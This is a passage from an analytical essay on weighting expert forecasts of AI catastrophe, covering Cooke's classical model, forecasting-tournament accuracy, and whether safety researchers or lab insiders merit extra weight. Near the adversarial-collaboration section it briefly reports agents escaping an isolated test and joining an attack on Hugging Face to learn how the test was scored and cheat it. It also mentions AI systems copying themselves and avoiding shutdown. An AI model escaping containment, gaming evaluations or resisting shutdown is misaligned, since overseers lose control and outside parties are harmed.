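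The three numbers divide the possible answers into four intervals. Over many questions, a well-calibrated expert's true values should fall into them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Cooke (2016), in *Cross Validation of Classical Model for Structured Expert Judgment*, measures the mismatch between these target shares (p) and the shares that actually occurred (s) over N seed questions:

T = 2N · [s1·ln(s1/p1) + s2·ln(s2/p2) + s3·ln(s3/p3) + s4·ln(s4/p4)]

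If the expert is perfectly calibrated and the questions are independent, T approximately follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the p-value, the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large. It runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

An invented expert, Ben, answers ten seed questions. Two true values fall below his 5% quantile, three fall in each of the middle intervals, and two fall above his 95% quantile. Each outer interval contributes 0.2·ln(0.2/0.05) = 0.277, and each middle interval contributes 0.3·ln(0.3/0.45) = −0.122. The four terms sum to 0.311, and multiplying by 2N = 20 gives T = 6.2, for a p-value of about 0.10. Ben was overconfident, since 40% of the true values fell outside ranges that should have missed only 10%, but a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly on about one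 in ten such tests.

An expert who gives enormous ranges can be well calibrated and still useless. The model therefore computes an information score, which compares the expert's distribution with a flat one over the whole range of plausible answers. On a scale from 0 to 100, quantiles of 40, 50 and 60 give an information score of 2·0.05·ln(0.05/0.4) + 2·0.45·ln(0.45/0.1) = 1.15. Quantiles of 30, 50 and 70 give 0.55, so halving the width of the range roughly doubles the score here. The calculation doesn't use the true values, so anyone can get a high information score by writing three numbers close together.

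An expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score multiplied by their information score. The table adds two more invented experts, Ana and Cem, and assumes that each expert gives ranges of the same width on all ten questions.

| Expert | True values in the four intervals | Calibration | Typical 90% range | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 30 to 70 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 79% |
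| Ben | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 | 40 to 60 | 1.15 | 0.12 | 20% |
| Cem | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 45 to 55 | 1.76 | 0.003 | 0.6% |

Ana's 0.83 is the highest calibration score possible with ten questions. Cem's ranges are a quarter as wide as hers, which triples his information score, but his poor calibration cuts his product by a factor of more than 400. Calibration determines most of the weight, and information mainly separates experts who are about equally well calibrated.

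The model also gives zero weight to experts whose calibration score falls below a cutoff. Cooke's theory requires a cutoff so that experts do best in the long run by stating their real quantiles, but it doesn't fix the level. The software therefore tries different cutoffs, scores each resulting pool as if it were an expert, and keeps the cutoff whose pool scores best. This often gives zero weight to experts with good scores, but Cooke considers their input already covered by the remaining experts.

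Cooke's calibration score rewards forecasters whose probabilities match how often events happen, which ordinary accuracy scores don't always do. In *Response to discussants* (2008), he imagines two people who forecast rain on 1,000 days, each spreading their forecasts evenly from 5% to 95%. For the first person, it rains on 5% of the days with a 5% forecast, 15% of the days with a 15% forecast, and so on. For the second, it never rains when the forecast is below 50% and always rains when it is above. The second person gets the better ordinary score (0.835 against 0.665, where higher is better) despite very poor calibration. Cooke takes this as a reason to avoid such scores when setting weights. A farmer would still prefer the second forecaster, who separates rainy days from dry ones, so an organiser has to decide which skill the weights should reward.

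### Does it beat equal weights?

*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) examines 33 studies that used the classical model between 2006 and March 2015, on subjects including volcanic eruptions, airport safety and the chance of Asian carp establishing themselves in Lake Erie. Panels of 4 to 21 experts answered 7 to 17 seed questions each. *Expert elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) reports that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate, and that the best expert's calibration score was typically 890,000 times the worst expert's.

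Cooke calls weights based on these scores "performance weights". Colson and Cooke found that performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of the 33 studies, but they scored both pools on the seed questions that had set the weights. This is weak evidence, because methods tend to look good on the data used to tune them.

Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, tested how well performance weights do on new questions. He removed one test question at a time, set the weights from the others, and used the pool to predict the missing answer. Performance weights beat equal weights in 9 of 14 studies. If neither method were better, chance would produce nine or more wins about 21% of the time, so this wasn't good evidence for performance weights. Clemen compared equal weights to an index fund because both seem hard to beat.

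Cooke replied that removing questions one at a time biases the test against performance weights. Suppose a coin lands heads five times and tails five times, and one expert put the probability of heads at 80% and the other at 20%. They did equally well, so each gets half the weight and the pool says 50%. If one tail is removed, the remaining tosses favour the expert who said 80% by four to one, and the pool gives the removed tail a probability of only 32%. The same happens to the result of every other toss when it is removed. Over all ten, the pools in the test assign the results about a hundredth of the probability that the original pool did.

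The bias is real, but Cooke still had to show that performance weights could win a fairer test. He took 13 older studies with at least 16 seed questions each, set the weights using half of the questions and scored them on the other half, then swapped the halves. Performance weights won 20 of 26 comparisons, and he calculates a 0.0012 probability of that happening by chance. The evidence is somewhat weaker than that, because each study supplies two comparisons with the same experts. Other researchers got mixed results. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng found a significant advantage for performance weights in an analysis of 28 studies but not in a later analysis of 40, though some of their figures don't match those from the standard software.

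Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani (2014), in *The effect of the number of seed variables on the performance of Cooke's classical model*, tried every way of dividing the seed questions in 62 studies, and performance weights won in 45. Colson and Cooke preferred to set the weights on 80% of the questions and test on the remaining 20%, because weights based on a few questions are unstable. Performance weights won in 26 of the 33 newer studies. By 2020 Cooke and colleagues had 49 studies with 530 experts, and performance weights won in 42 of them.

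Performance weights do better than equal weights mainly because they give narrower ranges. Colson and Cooke found that performance-weighted pools were about twice as informative as equally weighted ones, but slightly worse calibrated on new questions. In the larger set, the average calibration score was 0.43 for performance weights and 0.54 for equal weights. A perfectly calibrated source would average 0.5.

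For people who only want a best guess, asking experts for ranges matters more than how the experts are weighted. Cooke and colleagues compared performance-weighted and equally weighted pools with a simple average of the experts' medians. The simple average's typical error was 1.65 times that of the performance-weighted pool and 1.46 times that of the equally weighted pool, so switching from equal to performance weights reduced the error by only about 12%. On the salmonella question, the experts' medians averaged 533, while the medians of both pools were close to the true value of 200.

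There is also good evidence that some experts are reliably better than others at this kind of question. Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers at random among the members of each panel to see how much scores would differ by luck alone. The gaps between experts were much larger in the real panels than in the shuffled ones.

Cooke is an author of most of the favourable analyses, although the data are public. The method can also fail badly, as in a study on the effectiveness of surgical procedures, where the performance-weighted pool scored less than half as well as the equally weighted one on new questions. Colson and Cooke found that the method did better when the panel had at least one very well-calibrated expert, but they found no link between its success and the number of experts or seed questions.

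All of these tests use some seed questions to predict others. Colson and Cooke note that researchers rarely get to observe the quantities a study is about, which is why they consult experts. The record therefore shows that skill carries over between similar questions from one field, but provides much less evidence about whether it carries over to harder questions.

### Applying the model to AI catastrophe

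Cooke's list of the 33 studies covers terrorism, nuclear waste and earthquakes, but not AI. To use the method on AI catastrophe, an organiser could set the weights with seed questions about AI, then apply those weights to the experts' credences. Suppose Ana puts the probability of catastrophe at 2%, Ben at 30% and Cem at 10%. The pooled estimate is 14% with equal weights and 7.7% with the weights in the table.

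That result depends heavily on a few answers. If the true value for one seed question, say the cost of training a model, had fallen below Ana's lowest quantile instead of just above her median, her calibration score would have dropped from 0.83 to 0.31 and her weight from 79% to 59%. The pooled probability of catastrophe would have nearly doubled, to 13.2%. More seed questions would make the weights steadier, as long as the questions were independent.

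Questions about AI progress are often not independent. If AI improves faster than almost everybody expected, scores on many tests will beat forecasts together. Suppose this one surprise puts the true answers to five of an expert's ten questions above the expert's 95% quantiles, and the other five between the median and the 95% quantile. The expert's calibration score is then about 0.00002, which would almost certainly mean zero weight. The model treats the result as five separate mistakes. Cooke defends the independence assumption by arguing that the organiser wants experts who don't need to learn from the seed answers, but with AI the assumption could mean discarding someone for being wrong about a single trend.

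The choice of seed questions affects which forecasters get more weight. Questions about AI benchmarks will probably favour people who follow AI research, and questions about wars, elections and prices will probably favour generalists. Since these groups give very different estimates of AI catastrophe, an organiser who picks the seed questions can influence the pooled result without looking at anybody's estimate.

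### How the XPT's forecasters have done

Superforecasters were chosen by a kind of performance weighting. Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, which won a US intelligence research agency's five-year forecasting tournament on current events, picked them from more than 3,000 participants by their results. Colson and Cooke point out that this effectively gives zero weight to 98% of the participants.

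Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) reports that superforecasters still outperformed AI systems on a benchmark of forecasting skill early this year. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in that result, but it acknowledges that most questions resolved so far are short-range ones with plenty of data, and that the longer-range questions are still open.

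The XPT included short-range questions as well as questions about 2100, so the same people can be compared on both. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute scored the 169 participants on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts did about equally well. According to the institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was only 0.18 standard deviations and wasn't statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose average score would have been around the 3rd percentile of participants.

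The individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of all the forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the median did not clearly beat extending the trend.

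The groups differed on AI, which averages over all 38 questions don't show. The table shows the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome of four AI questions.

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (academic multiple choice) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
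| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated progress in AI, and superforecasters did so more. Both overestimated progress in climate technology, where experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Superforecasters seem to expect less technological change than experts do, which made their forecasts more accurate than the experts' on climate technology but less accurate on AI.

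An organiser could therefore get different weights from the same tournament. Scores on all 38 questions support roughly equal weights for the experts and the superforecasters. For the four AI questions alone, one simple rule weights each group by the probability it gave to the actual results. If the four questions were independent, the experts would count about 65 times as much as the superforecasters (2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7). If all four reflect the same surprise about AI, each group's average probability is a better guide, and the experts would count about 2.5 times as much.

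The XPT median forecasts for AI-caused extinction were 3% for AI specialists and 0.38% for superforecasters. Equal weights give a pooled estimate of 1.7%, weights of 2.5 to 1 in the specialists' favor give 2.3%, and weights of 65 to 1 give 3.0%. Giving the specialists even more weight can't raise the estimate above their own 3%.

The institute also checked whether participants' short-run accuracy was correlated with their estimates of long-run risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

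If accuracy is unrelated to risk estimates, weighting by accuracy will on average leave the pooled estimate where it was. Let w be each person's score and p their credence. The average of w·p equals the average of w times the average of p, plus the covariance of w and p, so dividing by the average of w gives:

P = average(p) + r · sd(p) · sd(w) / average(w)

Here r is the correlation between scores and credences, and sd is the standard deviation. When r is zero, P equals the plain average. But with only 169 participants, the true correlation could be as much as 0.15 in either direction. If credences have a standard deviation of 23 points, as they did among machine learning researchers in 2023, and the scores' standard deviation equals their average, a correlation of 0.15 would move the pooled estimate by about 3.5 points.

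Cooke's weights usually vary far more than that, because they concentrate on a few experts. When one person has 79% of the weight, the pooled estimate is mostly that person's credence in catastrophe. If scores and credences are unrelated, that credence is nearly a random draw from the panel's.

### LEAP's first scores

LEAP is younger than the XPT, but some of its forecasts have already proved wrong. In its fourth wave, from 20 November to 20 December 2025, panellists forecast the best score any AI model would reach on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, so the median forecast for 2026 is certain to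 be too low.

The score is based on 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. According to a note beneath the institute's post, earlier models had solved three of the 15 between them, though none had solved more than one. AI capabilities therefore improved less than the best score did. But the forecasters were asked about the best score, and any who thought the benchmark was noisy should have allowed for a model scoring well by luck.

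Respondents to the eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, forecast the time horizons measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of software task, in human working time, that it completes 80% of the time. The longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts for the end of 2026 of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public.

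On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which already exceeded the public's median forecast. The experts' median had allowed for an increase of 1.9 hours by the end of the year, and the record rose by 1.6 hours within three weeks. The experts and superforecasters can still be right, but only if the record rises by less than half an hour in the remaining months.

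We can learn something from these misses about the panel as a whole, but much less about which panellists deserve more weight. For that, the organisers need individual scores on many questions. They plan to look at this, and say that they are "excited to identify the forecasters who were most accurate" on questions like the LiveCodeBench one and see what those people believe about other topics. Panellists disagreed enough to make this worthwhile. For example, a quarter of the superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% on the benchmark by 2030.

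### Does short-range skill carry over?

Weighting credences in AI catastrophe by scores on seed questions assumes that people who are good at questions that resolve soon are also better at judging an event that has never happened. The best argument for this assumption is that both tasks use some of the same habits. A good forecaster looks for base rates, notices when a question is really several questions, and doesn't write 90% when the evidence supports only 60%. Cooke's shuffling test shows that some of this skill is a lasting trait, at least across questions from one field. The XPT's participants also did much better than the educated public on subjects as different as nuclear weapons and solar power.

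A narrower argument covers only test questions about AI. The speed of AI progress affects the risk, as LEAP's conditional forecasts show, so somebody who is repeatedly surprised by AI progress is probably wrong about something relevant. But this may be a better reason to revise their answer than to reduce their weight. If superforecasters gave a low probability of catastrophe partly because they expected slow progress, their own reasoning implies a higher probability now. Reducing their weight would also discount whatever they understand about how institutions respond to danger, which the benchmarks don't test.

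The main argument against the premise is that the two kinds of question may require almost entirely different skills. People could do well on many of the XPT's short-range questions by assuming that the near future would resemble the recent past. For an unprecedented event, that assumption always implies that the event won't happen, so it is useless or worse. Judging AI catastrophe depends on questions such as whether a system much more capable than humans would pursue goals its makers didn't intend, and knowing next year's hydrogen price doesn't help answer them. The XPT's near-zero correlations don't prove that the skills are unrelated, since nobody knows who is right about catastrophe, but they do mean that short-range accuracy can't settle the participants' disagreement.

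Another problem is that short-range questions can hardly test small probabilities. Suppose two forecasters answer questions about unrelated rare events, and one always says 3% while the other always says 0.38%. If none of the events happens in 38 questions, the probability of that result is 31% on the first forecaster's numbers and 87% on the second's, so the evidence favours the second by less than three to one. After 100 questions without an event, the ratio would be about 14 to one. But even those 100 questions would favour someone who says one in ten million over someone who says 0.38% by only about 1.5 to one.

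A forecaster who always gives tiny probabilities to disasters will usually have an excellent record, whether the habit comes from insight or from a lack of imagination. Only a disaster that the forecaster had dismissed would reveal the difference. A short record more easily exposes the opposite fault, because someone who gives 20% to many unlikely events will soon turn out to have overestimated them. Performance weights based on short-range questions may therefore lower a pooled estimate of catastrophe even when the people with low estimates don't understand the risk any better.

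Choosing better questions would help more than asking more of them. In its later study of two opposing camps, the Forecasting Research Institute had the 22 participants look for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would most change their minds about AI risk. Seed questions chosen this way would at least be connected to the disagreement. It would also be harder for an organiser to favour one side by choosing convenient subjects, because both sides would have agreed on the questions in advance.

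More XPT questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% probability and experts 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by nine to one. If he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 0.99 to 0.91, or about 1.09 to one, and the two groups' relative standing will barely change.

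## Should people who study AI risk count for more?

If test scores can't show whose estimate of AI catastrophe to trust, knowledge of the subject might. Safety researchers have spent years on the question, but they deserve extra weight only if that work has made their estimates more accurate. A cardiologist's opinion on chest pain counts for more than a passer-by's because cardiologists have seen what happened to thousands of earlier patients. Safety researchers have no such record to learn from, because nobody has seen an AI catastrophe.

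### Which experts know about which step

An AI catastrophe requires several things to go wrong, and no profession studies all of them. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought worried experts and sceptical forecasters together for *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) to find out why they disagreed. Their different answers to four questions were among the main reasons, and different people know something about each question.

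| Question | Who knows something about it | What they can't know yet |
|---|---|---|
| How soon will AI far surpass people in every relevant field? | Machine learning researchers, and economists who study investment and computing | Whether current methods will go that far |
| How often will AI systems develop goals that could lead to human extinction? | Safety researchers, who test models for such behaviour | Whether findings on today's models hold for much more capable ones |
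| Will killing every human remain difficult for an advanced AI? | Biologists, weapons specialists and people who study past disasters | What something cleverer than people could do |
| How well will society respond to the danger? | Economists, political scientists and historians of accidents | Whether there will be time and warning |

The table has no row for superforecasters because their skill at turning other people's evidence into a probability helps with all four questions. They still depend on the specialists for the evidence.

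The worried group ended the study with a median of 20% for an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, and the sceptics with 0.12%. Both groups put the chance of powerful AI by then at about 90%. Suppose three more things must then go wrong, and each group gives all three the same probability. The worried group's 20% implies about 61% for each (0.9 × 0.61³ ≈ 0.2), and the sceptics' 0.12% implies about 11%. A five- or sixfold difference on each step is therefore enough to produce a 167-fold difference in the final estimates.

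An organiser could pool the groups' answers to each question instead of pooling their totals. If the worried group gives 61% on each of the three questions and the sceptics give 11%, the average is 36% per question and about 4% overall, compared with 10% from averaging the two totals. Averaging the totals makes sense if one group is right about everything, while averaging by question makes sense if each question is a separate toss-up between them. Trusting the worried group entirely on AI systems' goals and the sceptics on the other two questions gives only 0.7%, so an organiser can defer to safety researchers on the subject they study and still end up far below their overall estimate.

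Breaking the risk into separate probabilities helps only if the people estimating each one know something about it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses four probabilities, but describes its values as "rough numerical guesses" that have to fit totals experts had already given, so the values add no evidence.

### Status, experience and accuracy

Research on expert judgment gives little reason to weight people by reputation. For *Expert Status and Performance* (2011), Burgman, McBride and colleagues ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand with 123 specialists in fields such as medicine, ecology and animal health. Participants rated themselves and one another, from 0 to 10, on how well they would answer test questions in their field. They then answered five to ten questions, discussed them, and answered again.

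People agreed closely about who the experts were. Their ratings of themselves had a correlation of 0.85 with their peers' ratings of them, and the correlation was high even in workshops where most participants were strangers who had introduced themselves in about a minute. The correlation between peer ratings and accuracy was not statistically significant in any of the six workshops. Its average, giving larger workshops more weight, was about 0.18, so status accounted for about 3% of the variation in accuracy. The true link may be somewhat stronger, because ten questions are a poor measure of accuracy. But in every workshop except one, the group's average after discussion did at least about as well as its most respected member.

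*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* reports a similar exercise with 76 participants who answered questions about the Great Barrier Reef. Performance did not clearly differ by title (Prof or Dr versus Mr, Ms and the like), age, type of employer (government, university or other), or whether they had been asked for expert advice on the reef before. The 54 who had published at least one report or paper seemed better calibrated than the 22 who hadn't. Some involvement with a subject may therefore help, even if further prestige doesn't.

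For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock collected forecasts over many years from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics. Specialists did hardly better than well-informed people from other fields. Part of the trouble is that experts can often make forecasts too vague to be proved wrong. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, gives the example of a warning that a country "may soon be facing a currency crisis", which sounds authoritative but has no deadline or definition of a crisis.

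Experience improves judgment in some fields. Burgman and colleagues mention weather forecasters, who find out the next day whether they were right. Safety researchers get this kind of feedback on experiments with current models, but not on their estimates of extinction risk.

The psychologists David Budescu and Eva Chen proposed contribution weights, which are based on how much worse a group's past forecasts would have been without each person. Suppose three people estimate a quantity at 110, 112 and 85, and the true value is 100. The person who said 85 made the largest error, but the average is 102.3 with that estimate and 111 without it. Safety researchers might improve a pool in the same way, by offsetting an error that everyone else shares, even if their own numbers are too high. But nobody can calculate their contribution to estimates of catastrophe, because that requires known outcomes.

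### Learning or selection?

Safety researchers give higher estimates than other machine learning researchers. They may have learned something that raised their estimates, or people who were already worried may have been more likely to become safety researchers.

Selection alone can produce a large gap. Suppose that 10% of machine learning researchers put the risk at 30% and the other 90% put it at 3%. The mean is 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 3% = 5.7%. Now suppose that worried researchers are k times as likely as the others to move into safety work, and that nobody ever changes their mind. If s is the share of worried people among all researchers, their share among those who move is:

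k·s / (k·s + 1 − s)

With s = 0.1 and k = 10, that is 1 / 1.9, or about 53%. The mean among safety researchers is then 0.53 × 30% + 0.47 × 3%, or about 17%, although nobody has learned anything.

| How much likelier the worried are to enter (k) | Worried share of safety researchers | Their mean estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5.7% |
| 3 | 25% | 9.8% |
| 10 | 53% | 17.2% |
| 30 | 77% | 23.8% |

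People also leave the field. If half of the unworried safety researchers in the k = 10 case quit because they decide the work isn't important, the mean rises from 17.2% to 21.6%, again without anyone changing their estimate.

Learning could produce the same figures. If worried people were no more likely than others to enter the field, but studying AI risk raised each entrant's estimate by 11.5 points, safety researchers would also average 17.2%. A single survey can't distinguish selection from learning, but the two call for very different weights. If selection explains the whole gap, the safety researchers' answers add no information beyond the 5.7% mean, and giving them extra weight counts the worried people twice. If learning explains the whole gap, and what the researchers learned is true, everyone else should move to 17.2%.

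In between, let L be the share of the gap that comes from learning. If other researchers would move by the same amount once they learned the same things, the best estimate is:

P = (1 − L) × 5.7% + L × 17.2%

So the right weight on safety researchers is the share of the gap that learning explains. If that is 30%, P is about 9.2%.

People who worry about AI are more likely to become safety researchers, but that doesn't show that their worries are wrong. Some may have entered the field because they understood the danger sooner than their colleagues. The average for all researchers already includes their estimates, however, so the question is whether those estimates should get extra weight.

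In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment to the cause in the AI safety community. Selection also affects the other groups. Machine learning researchers tend to be people who expect a lot from AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor see a strong overlap between forecasters and effective altruism, a movement that has made AI risk one of its main concerns. Forecasters' estimates also depend on which forecasters one asks. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) mentions a 2023 group of nine "expert forecasters" who gave a 30.5% chance of an AI catastrophe killing most of humanity by 2200, far above the XPT superforecasters' estimates for AI.

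The clearest way to tell whether people's estimates come from studying AI risk or led them to study it would be to ask doctoral students for their estimates before they choose a field and again some years later, including those who left. Interviews with people already in the field can't show this. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of interviews about safety research, acknowledges that everyone interviewed already took the idea of AI as an existential risk at least somewhat seriously. The AI Impacts survey covers a broader population, and its respondents who had thought most about the subject gave a median of 9% instead of 5%, but that may be because worried people think about it more.

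### Does familiarity with safety research make people worry?

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with a background in machine learning, most of them academics. He asked how well they knew certain AI safety ideas and how much they agreed, on a scale of 1 to 5, with statements such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". One of the ideas was instrumental convergence, the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue subgoals such as self-preservation whatever their main objective. Only 21% said they knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name.

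Respondents who knew more about AI safety concepts tended to be more worried. Those more familiar with instrumental convergence were less likely to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated (correlation −0.23). Among respondents who knew about scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the others. Field found two broad outlooks, AI as a controllable tool and AI as an uncontrollable agent, and thinks that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research.

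That may be right, but worried people also have more reason to read about AI safety. Whichever influences the other, a correlation of −0.23 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in opinion. *The Economics of p(doom)* cites Field as showing that experts disagree partly because of their different exposure to safety arguments, but his data don't show that.

Field also ran an experiment, which is better suited to the question because he assigned the readings at random. He gave each participant one short reading and compared their answers before and after it. Three of the readings warned about technology, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a *WIRED* article on AI that mentioned neither artificial general intelligence nor existential risk. Participants' worry rose slightly, but not enough for Field to conclude that the readings had any effect.

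The experiment could have detected only a large effect. Just 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 for each reading. If answers varied as much as Field's, the difference between two groups of that size would have a standard error of about a third of a point on the five-point scale, although comparing people with their own earlier answers reduces that error. The effect of a reading that takes under five minutes is also weak evidence of what several years in the field would do.

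The comparison between professions is weaker still. Safety researchers' average agreement with the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. But every average Field reports for safety researchers is a multiple of one-seventh (1.57 is 11/7, for example), so probably only seven people answered. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship programme that funded the study. Field also acknowledges that people interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply. He asked for agreement with statements rather than probabilities, so his results can't show how many percentage points of risk are associated with knowing more.

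### Eleven against eleven

The study by Rosenberg and colleagues was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It tested the effect of learning more thoroughly than Field's short readings did, because each group had eight weeks to teach the other what it knew.

The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts on AI or related risks. The 11 worried participants were all experts, referred by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by other people in effective altruism. In April and May 2023 both groups read background material, wrote forecasts and argued online and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

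The sceptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's from 25% to 20%. Many participants said their changes had nothing to do with the arguments made during the project. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap, since each group could summarise the other's case well.

If safety researchers' high estimates came from arguments that other people hadn't heard, the sceptics should have moved towards those estimates after 80 hours with the arguments. They didn't move much, which counts against the simplest version of the learning explanation. The worried group may still know things that take years of work to absorb, but the sceptics might say the same about their experience of forecasting. The organisers also chose people for how strongly they disagreed, which probably left out people who were easy to persuade, so the 22 participants can't show how ordinary researchers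 would respond.

One of the best short-term questions the two groups found for testing their disagreement was whether METR or a similar organisation would find by 2030 that an AI system had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The answer should close the gap between the median pair of participants by about 5%, or 1.2 of 22.7 points. The sceptics said that demonstrations would move them more than theory. In July 2026, SMARTmania reports, about 700 of OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test and took part in an attack on the company Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the test was scored and how to cheat it. Asking the same 22 people again would show whether an incident like that is enough to change the sceptics' estimates.

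More of the disagreement concerned the long run. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years, through extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being, and the worried group gave 40%. But the median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the worried group from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived.

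These are judgments about which precedent to use, and knowledge of AI doesn't settle them. The worried group also trusted theoretical arguments with many steps more than the sceptics did. One commenter on the organisers' Effective Altruism Forum summary suggested that this may reflect the group's position rather than a taste for theory, because people who predict a break with the past have to argue for it, while those who expect continuity can point to the historical record. Another replied that this was probably right, but that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and one that fails to persuade clever people with good forecasting records probably isn't good enough. This commenter added that safety researchers have more to lose by changing their minds, because if they are right they are among the most important people in history.

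### People inside the companies

Staff at the companies that build the most capable models see unreleased systems, internal test results and mistakes that outsiders may never hear about. In September 2026 several of them described the danger in public. The Daily Beast's *AI Insiders Issue Terrifying Warning to All Humanity* reports that Hubinger put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% and said Anthropic still has no plan for reliably aligning superintelligent systems with human goals.

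Hubinger is very well placed to know whether Anthropic has such a plan. His job gives him much less insight into how governments would react to a dangerous system or how hard it would be to kill everyone, and the 10% depends on those things too. Insiders' reports about their companies therefore deserve more weight than their probabilities. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* criticizes reporters for assuming that the people who make the technology must know best, and quotes the linguist Emily Bender lamenting "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle".

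Insiders' private knowledge of a model's capabilities also tends to become public when the company releases it. If insiders' fear comes from unreleased systems, outsiders' estimates should rise soon after each release towards insiders' earlier estimates. Researchers could check this by asking both groups the same question every few months.

Insiders have ties that could push their estimates up or down. Some cynics think large AI companies talk about danger to attract regulation that would keep out competitors, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* Working among worried colleagues could also raise a person's estimate. Staff salaries, and often shares, depend on the company's success, which could lower estimates, as could the discomfort of thinking that one's own work might kill everyone. Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic, denied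 that the warnings were marketing and said executives and senior researchers soften their language for the press and express more fear in private. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies signed an open letter complaining that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns, according to Semafor's *AI workers warn that companies are silencing their concerns*.

People also select themselves by staying at AI companies or leaving them. In Palisade's interviews, Nanda said he would quit Google DeepMind if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risks, while Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thought AI development needed real government oversight. A survey of current staff would miss people like Ladish. Palisade's interviews can't correct for this because they don't cover a representative sample, and Irving's estimate of roughly one half is one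 person's opinion. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, another interviewee, told viewers to be suspicious of her because the company pays her.

Not every insider who speaks out fears extinction. David Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports and resigned over what he saw as a broken safety culture. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, describes him as not especially worried about existential risk. Someone pooling estimates would therefore be wrong to count every resignation as a vote for a high p(doom).

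Someone who changes their mind is more informative than someone who has always been worried, because selection into the field can't explain the change. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) presents Paul Christiano, a leading safety researcher, as an example, but he seems to have changed his view of the timing more than of the overall risk. He had long expected AI to advance fairly gradually and to be made safe. In September 2026, as he announced that he was joining OpenAI's nonprofit safety team, he warned of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". However, *The Economics of p(doom)* had already listed him at about 50% in 2025.

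### Does anybody have special knowledge?

Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody deserves extra weight on this question. In their original essay, they claimed that forecasters of AI catastrophe "aren't drawing on any special knowledge, evidence, or models" that would make their hunches more credible than anyone else's. They republished it in September 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, adding in a preface that today's estimates are no more rigorous than those of 2024. They don't object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the LEAP panel.

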